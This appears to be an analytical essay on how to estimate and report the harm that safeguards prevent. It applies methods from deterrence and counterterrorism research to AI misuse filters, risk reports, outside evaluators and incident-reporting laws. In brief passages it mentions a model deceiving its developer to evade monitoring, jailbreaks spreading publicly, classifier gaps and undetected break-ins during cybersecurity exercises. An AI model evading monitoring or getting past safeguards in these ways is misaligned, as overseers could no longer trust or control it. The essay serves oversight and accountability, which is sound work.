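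In *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, Manski and Pepper (2011) applied this method to US homicides. No state could use the death penalty in 1975, but 32 states had legalised it by 1977. In those states the homicide rate fell from 10.3 to 9.7 per 100,000 people, which suggests that the laws reduced it by 0.6. But the 1977 rate was only 6.9 in the other states, which suggests that the laws increased it by 2.8. A difference-in-differences comparison gives an increase of 0.5. Each figure depends on a different assumption about what would have happened without the laws.

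Manski and Pepper began by assuming only that no group of states would have averaged more than 35 homicides per 100,000 people under the opposite policy. (The highest rate in any state was 32.8.) They then added assumptions.

| Assumption added | Effect of the laws on homicides per 100,000 people |
|---|---|
| Rates under the opposite policy would be between 0 and 35 | −19.8 to +15.2 |
| The laws would have the same average effect in 1975 and 1977 | −9.6 to +15.2 |
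| Other causes changed the national rate by between −5 and +3 | −5.8 to +12.7 |
| Other causes didn't change the national rate | −2.8 to +7.7 |

Even the last range leaves open whether the laws reduced or increased homicide. Reporting a single number requires stronger assumptions than any of these.

The same method works for a safeguard against a catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe would cause $5 billion of damage (all the numbers in this example are invented).

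| Assumption added | Reduction in yearly probability (percentage points) | Expected harm averted per year |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard never adds to the danger, and the chance without it is at most 4% | 0 to 4 | $0 to $200 million |
| The safeguard removes at most 75% of the risk | 0 to 3 | $0 to $150 million |
| It removes at least 25%, and the chance without it is at least 0.4% | 0.1 to 3 | $5 million to $150 million |
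| It removes exactly half | 0.2 to 2 | $10 million to $100 million |
| The chance without it is exactly 3% | 1.5 | $75 million |

Tests can support assumptions about what share of the risk a safeguard removes. But claiming that the safeguard prevents any harm also requires a lower bound above zero on the risk without it, and the absence of past incidents can't provide one.

A wide range can be enough for a decision, though a common objection is that such ranges are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran, who had helped develop an early version of the idea for surveys with missing answers, dismissed the results for this reason in 1977. But if the safeguard in the example cost $250 million a year, it wouldn't be worth buying even under the weakest assumptions, while at $3 million it would be worth buying under the first three.

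If the safeguard costs $50 million, only the assumption of exactly 3% settles whether it is worth the cost, and that assumption is the hardest to defend. An analyst who assumed 1% instead would estimate the harm averted at $25 million and reject the safeguard. Manski argues in *Acceptance speech* (2026) that false certainty also hides the value of further research. A developer that treats 3% as a fact has no reason to pay for a better estimate.

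For choices like this, Manski suggests minimax regret, a rule that picks the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Suppose the developer accepts the range of $10 million to $100 million. If it buys the safeguard, the worst case is that it spends $50 million to avert $10 million of harm, a loss of $40 million. If it doesn't, the worst case is that it saves $50 million and allows $100 million of harm, a loss of $50 million. The rule therefore favours buying. If the top of the range were $80 million, it would favour not buying, so the choice can depend on the most harm the analyst considers possible.

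### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis avoids estimating the danger. The analyst works out how large it would have to be to justify the safeguard, then asks whether that is plausible:

break-even probability = cost ÷ (damage × share of the risk removed)

In the same invented example, the safeguard costs $50 million a year and halves the probability of an event that would cause $5 billion in damage. It pays for itself if the probability without it exceeds 2% a year ($50 million ÷ $2.5 billion). People who disagree about the exact probability may still agree on whether it is above 2%.

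Mueller and Stewart used this method to judge the extra $75 billion a year that they estimated the US was spending on domestic counterterrorism after the September 11, 2001 attacks. They assumed that the extra spending halved the risk, which they considered generous. They calculated how many attacks a year there would have to be without any security measures for the extra spending to break even.

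| Type of attack | Assumed loss per attack | Attacks per year needed |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 |
| September 11 attacks | $200 billion | 0.75 |
| Nuclear bomb at a port | $1 trillion | 0.15 |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 0.03 |

They concluded that the increase was probably too large. They counted 54 known cases of Islamist terrorists planning or committing violence in the United States in the 12 years after September 2001, with 19 people killed. They judged the FBI's counterterrorism work, which cost $3 billion a year, more favorably. If that work removed 90% of the risk, it would pay for itself by countering one attack on the scale of September 11 every 60 years.

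One objection is that the answer depends heavily on the assumed damage. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), Mueller and Stewart calculated that the extra spending would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year like the attempted car bombing in Times Square. Their later figure was 300 such attacks, of which the spending would have to stop half. The calculation doesn't use a count of real attacks, so the change must come from their figures for cost, damage and effectiveness.

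Very large harms can also justify almost any safeguard. If the catastrophe in the invented example caused $5 trillion of damage instead of $5 billion, the break-even probability would fall from 2% to 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000 a year. Nobody can tell from experience whether the actual probability is above or below that. Mueller and Stewart complain that officials dwell on nuclear explosions in Manhattan while most of the money goes towards stopping much smaller attacks. They quote the security expert Bruce Schneier, who warns that worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite. For example, someone could use it to oppose a strict biology filter, because the filter might delay a vaccine in the next pandemic.

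Whether a safeguard is worth buying can depend on how much damage the event would do. Anthropic estimates the risk from new biological weapons at 0.0005% to 0.2% a year. Suppose that range describes the risk without a safeguard, and that the safeguard costs $50 million a year and halves the risk. Anthropic notes that even a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, which implies that such an event would cost well over $10 trillion. If the damage is $10 trillion, the break-even probability is 0.001% a year, which is inside the range, so the analysis doesn't settle whether the safeguard is worth buying. But Anthropic expects that a new weapon could be at least ten times as damaging as COVID-19. If the damage is $100 trillion, the break-even probability falls to 0.0001%, which is below the whole range, so the safeguard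 is worth buying.

The assumed damage matters less when comparing two safeguards against the same catastrophe. If one costs $50 million and removes 50% of the risk, and another costs $10 million and removes 20%, the cheaper one removes twice as much risk per dollar, whatever the catastrophe would cost. Mueller and Stewart similarly point out that air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's counterterrorism work but, in their judgment, reduce the risk by a negligible amount.

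### What could count against a claim of prevention

If a developer takes every rise in blocked requests as proof that its filter works, and every fall as proof that the filter deters people, no result could count against its claim. To make the claim testable, the developer has to say in advance what results it would expect if the filter did nothing.

Failed plots, like near misses in accidents, are useful evidence because they are more common than catastrophes. Suppose one group a year plots an attack, with a 2% chance of success without safeguards and a 0.5% chance with them (invented numbers again). If the police discover 30% of the plots, they should find about three in ten years. The chance of finding none would be only about 5%, so finding none would count against the claim that there are plots for the safeguards to defeat. With catastrophes that have a 2% yearly chance, it would take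 about 150 years without one to reach the same confidence.

Seized plans and computers can also show what role AI played. If plotters gave up after several models refused to help and they found no substitute, that would be good evidence that the safeguards prevented an attack. If they got the same help from an open-weight model, that would count against the claim that safeguards on closed models prevented harm. If they never needed AI, even a perfect filter would have made no difference to that plot. But investigators will mostly find plots by careless people, so a few cases can't show how well safeguards work against careful people.

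Officials sometimes say they have stopped many plots they can't disclose. Mueller and Stewart are sceptical, because police agencies usually publicise their successes. They cite the journalist Dana Priest, who asked officials to describe foiled plots even in general terms and received nothing. Secrecy can be justified, especially for weapons research, but outsiders can't give much weight to successes nobody has been able to check.

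Claims about deterrence need a different test, because deterred people leave no plots to discover. Mueller and Stewart ask why there were so few plots in the months and years after September 2001, before the new security measures were working. If these measures deterred terrorists, one would expect more plots before they took effect. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the public became much more watchful immediately after the attacks, and older security measures were already in place.

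If misuse increases after a safeguard lapses, that is evidence that the safeguard had been preventing some of it, particularly if the increase ends when the safeguard returns. A lapse can test deterrence only if potential offenders know about it. The gap in Anthropic's classifiers doesn't test deterrence, because the contractors presumably didn't know about the gap. A jailbreak that spreads on public forums would be a better test. If many people had been holding back because they expected refusals, the number of serious requests for help with weapons should rise until the developer fixes the problem. If the number doesn't change, that would be evidence against the safeguard deterring many people, provided that the developer can still detect such requests while the jailbreak works.

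## Reporting the estimate so that others can check it

In June 2013, newspapers used leaked documents to report that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The records listed which numbers called each other, but not what people said. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that its surveillance programmes had prevented more than 50 terrorist plots since the September 11 attacks (Simeone, *NSA Chief*, 2013). People with access to the secret files then checked his claim case by case, which is unusual for a claim of prevention.

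### Checking the 54 plots

The exact number was 54, of which 42 were plots and the rest involved people giving terrorists support such as money, according to the Daily Herald's *Surveillance prevented 54 terror cases, NSA says*. Only 13 of the 54 had a link to the United States. Alexander usually claimed that surveillance had "contributed to our understanding" of these cases. ProPublica's *How the NSA's Claim on Thwarted Terrorist Plots Has Spread* traces how they came to be described as 54 thwarted attacks in an NSA slideshow and by at least six members of Congress and several news organisations. In October 2013, Alexander conceded that the phone records had foiled only one or perhaps two plots, according to The Washington Times (2013).

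The most thorough check is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The board, an independent federal agency, found that 12 of the 54 cases had involved the phone records. For each of the 12, it read classified files and questioned the agencies to assess what the records had achieved and whether investigators could have got the same result by requesting only the suspects' records from phone companies. It sorted the contributions into seven kinds, and one case could count under several.

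| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects | 7 |
| Helped to rank leads in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Directly helped to discover a plot | 0 |
| Directly helped to disrupt a plot | 0 |

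The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to the investigation's outcome. The best-known case was a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered it by intercepting emails to an Al Qaeda courier in Pakistan. The phone records later supplied a previously unknown number, but it belonged to an accomplice the FBI already knew about. The records arguably helped to identify only one suspect, a man who had sent money to a Somali terrorist group. The FBI had investigated him before, and his number was already linked to other FBI investigations.

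This is strong evidence that the records had achieved little, because the government chose the cases and had a strong incentive to pick good ones. The programme probably also deterred little, since it was secret until 2013.

Two of the five members disagreed with the board's verdict on the programme's value. Rachel Brand argued that its main benefit was having the data ready for the next large plot. Elisebeth Collins Cook argued that ruling out false leads is valuable too, though she agreed that the government had not yet justified the programme's risks to privacy. The majority replied that the records had given no warning of three attempted attacks, including a failed car bombing in Times Square. Brand is right that 12 cases can't rule out a rare but large benefit. But people can claim such a benefit for almost any measure, so anyone who does should also estimate how likely it is.

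The board's method can also lead to a favourable finding. Most of the 54 cases relied on a different programme, which collects the communications of foreigners abroad. Later in 2014 the board largely endorsed that programme and linked it to well over 100 arrests, according to SecurityWeek.

### Checking AI cases in the same way

The board also recommended that the government develop a general method for assessing counterterrorism programmes, as King notes in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Data Collection*. For AI safeguards, a reviewer could adapt the board's own procedure:

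1. Take every case behind the developer's claim or, if there are too many, a random sample.
2. Find out how far the person had got when the safeguard intervened.
3. Work out what the person would probably have done without the safeguard, given their skills and the other tools available.
4. Look for evidence of what the person did afterwards.
5. Record whether the safeguard prevented the harm, delayed it or made no difference, or whether nobody can tell.

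Some well-known disruptions would fail this test. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead without OpenAI's help, and Mali's surveillance platform outlasted Anthropic's ban.

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covers part of step 3 by trying to judge uplift. A reviewer would also need to follow the attackers after the ban and draw cases at random instead of accepting the most notable ones. A positive finding is less convincing when the developer selects the cases, even though the NSA's selection of cases made the board's negative finding more convincing.

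Suppose a developer banned 4,000 accounts for planning fraud, and a reviewer examines 200 of them at random. The ban probably prevented a fraud in six cases and made no difference in 150. The other 44 cases are unclear. The bans prevented about 120 frauds (3% of 4,000) if they made no difference in any of the unclear cases, and about 1,000 (25%) if they prevented a fraud in all of them. Leaving out the unclear cases would hide most of this uncertainty.

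### Two checks on Anthropic's risk ratings

A mistake about the risk that remains with a safeguard in place also distorts the estimate of what the safeguard prevented. METR has since done a serious check of one of the ratings in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and Anthropic has done one of another.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. Anthropic based the claim mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who saw a 49% chance would have given the same answer as one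 who saw no chance.

Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it.

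METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate, but agreed that the risk was very low. It based that agreement on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field during months of public use. A developer's rating can therefore be right even if the argument for it is poor. Readers who see only the rating can't tell whether the same argument would fail for a stronger model.

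Anthropic checked the other rating itself. In August it corrected its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from very low to low, because of the contractors' chats that had run without classifiers. (It also raised its rating for misaligned AI from very low to low, but because of more recent incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.)

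The February report didn't cover the contractors' systems, so better tests of the classifiers wouldn't have exposed the mistake. METR's review, which covered a different section, didn't expose it either. Even a reviewer of the right section might have missed it, because there was no log of flagged chats to examine. To find it, a reviewer would have had to ask for a list of every system that gives people access to a model, then check which safeguards run on each. A developer that estimates harm averted should publish the share of use that the safeguard covered.

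Anthropic deserves credit for the correction. thezvi found the August report moderately reassuring, partly because Anthropic chose to reveal so many mistakes. But a self-assessment can't show how many other gaps remain.

### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review of the February report, but it did not, and it removed nothing from the review. The right to veto could still leave the public seeing only favourable reviews. Anthropic reduced that risk by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared.

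Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings but can no longer veto their reports, as Boero explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

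OpenAI followed in November by reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. SE Gyges (2026) answers in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges's conclusion goes too far, since METR published a critical review even while Anthropic held a veto. But the objection about authority is sound, because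 a bank can't revoke its supervisor's authority.

These evaluators could be more useful than any published statistic for estimating harm averted. They could draw their own random sample of conversations, check where a safeguard runs, and count the attempts it missed. Whether they do depends on the scope of their work, which so far has mostly concerned the risks of the models.

### What the law requires

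California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The narrow definition includes stolen model weights or a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

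New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has similar aims. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice also give regulators a report on each of these models, including test results and an explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable.

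The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that companies signed in September 2026, includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

| Rule | Deadline | What an analyst could learn |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Serious incidents |
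| New York, due to start on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Serious incidents |
| EU | Without undue delay | Serious incidents and, for regulators, test results |
| White House accord | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | Depends on what the auditors examine |

None of the three laws requires a count of attempts, or of the tasks or conversations in which an incident could have happened. They cover a miss only when it becomes a serious incident. An analyst could use the reports to check a claim that a certain harm never happens, but not to calculate how often a safeguard works.

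The deadlines also don't help with incidents that nobody has noticed. The first of Anthropic's break-ins during cybersecurity exercises happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, as the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) pointed out in a letter. Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A more thorough search finds more incidents, so the counts would be easier to compare if developers had to report how many records they searched and how they searched them.

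Legal filings and voluntary reports may describe different risks. In its February report, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, and it addresses California's legal definition in separate documents.

### Who benefits from which number

A developer benefits from a high estimate of the harm its safeguards prevent and a low estimate of the risk that remains. Outsiders can check whether the two are consistent, even if the developer publishes them in different places. Suppose a developer announces that its filter prevents 50 successful attacks a year, while its risk report puts the remaining risk at one attack in 100 years (invented numbers). Both can be true only if the filter stops all but about one in 5,000 of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If tests show that it stops 90%, then preventing 50 attacks implies that between five and six still succeed each year, so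 at least one of the published figures must be wrong.

A developer can also change the definition behind a rating. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" attackers. By August 2026 it covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web. Anthropic thinks its models may significantly help relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold. The new definition may reflect danger better, but it makes the ratings hard to compare over time. Anthropic could solve this by rating its models under both definitions in at least one report.

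Regulators have reasons to prefer certain numbers. Counting the reports they receive and the fines they impose lets them show that they are busy, much as the Financial Action Task Force grades countries largely on activity. They may also fear being blamed for dropping a useless measure more than they fear the burden of keeping it. In her dissent on the phone records, Cook warned that the intelligence agencies would be blamed for an attack if they failed to take preventive measures. Nobody faces similar blame for guarding against an attack that would never have happened.

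Outside evaluators depend on the company for access, so they have a reason not to offend it. Publishing who pays them, who chose the cases and who can end the arrangement lets readers judge how serious this conflict of interest is.

### Publishing a verdict on secret evidence

Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. Offenders could use a list of the requests that a filter misses to decide what to try. Publishing the signals behind account bans would help banned users avoid detection next time, and disclosing a gap before closing it would let people exploit it. Anthropic also withholds commercially sensitive information, such as details of its computing power and training.

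Outsiders don't need most of these details if someone they trust has checked them. The phone records board worked from classified files but published its reasoning, its count of cases and its members' dissents. It let the intelligence agencies check the facts in its draft analysis without showing them its conclusions. Officials also reviewed the report for secrets, and the board said the resulting changes did not affect its analysis.

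AI evaluators have adopted parts of this approach. For an earlier risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed METR the passages it had removed from the public version and asked whether removing them was appropriate. Four developers took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement is far more useful to readers than a redaction alone.

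A confidential review can also show that the public wording could be more informative. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Developers should publish the estimate and its range, because stating only whether the estimate is above or below a limit hides how close it is.

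Developers can often publish a less detailed account of a secret incident. Anthropic had one of its models review the August report, with access to internal documents. The review criticised the company for removing an important incident entirely instead of describing it in general terms. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair. A model reviewing its maker isn't independent, but outsiders can judge this suggestion on its merits.

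### A one-page reporting form

The form below covers a filter meant to stop people from using an AI email assistant to send companies false invoices. The filter and all the entries are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | From January to June 2026, the filter prevented about 240 invoice frauds, which would have cost victims $2.4 million. This is a gross figure, which ignores the cost of about 9,000 mistaken refusals. |
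| Baseline | The same assistant with the filter off, its other safeguards on and rival tools available. |
| Exposure | 42 million conversations. The filter covered 40 million of them, but did not run in a partner's app. |
| Attempts | About 4,000 (3,000 to 5,300). Reviewers found 50 fraudulent conversations in a random 100,000 of those covered, which implies 20,000 in total. An attempt takes five conversations on average. People who never asked are not included. |
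| Measured reduction | 12 percentage points (7.8 to 16.2). In a test on companies that had agreed to take part, 20% of 500 people succeeded with the filter off and 8% of another 500 with it on. They could not use other tools. |
| Displacement | Half of the frauds that the filter stops happen anyway with another tool (25% to 75%). |
| Range | 60 to 640 frauds, or $0.6 million to $6.4 million, with the estimates of attempts, reduction and displacement all at their least or most favourable ends. |
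| Assumption that matters most | Displacement. The estimate comes from interviews with only 12 convicted fraudsters. |
| Result that would refute it | In March 2027 the developer will repeat the test with 2,000 people in each group, who may use any other tool. The claim predicts a gap of six percentage points. A gap of three or less would refute it. |
| Who checked | An auditor whom the developer pays but who can publish without its approval. The auditor drew the sample and watched the test, but did not check the interviews. |

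The main estimate is 4,000 attempts × 12% × 50%, or 240 frauds prevented. At an average loss of $10,000, that is $2.4 million. Because the form gives each number separately, readers can replace the ones they doubt. A reader who thinks 90% of the frauds would happen anyway would get 48 frauds prevented and $480,000 in avoided losses. If the filter cost $1 million over the six months, it would be worth buying by the developer's estimate but not by that reader's.
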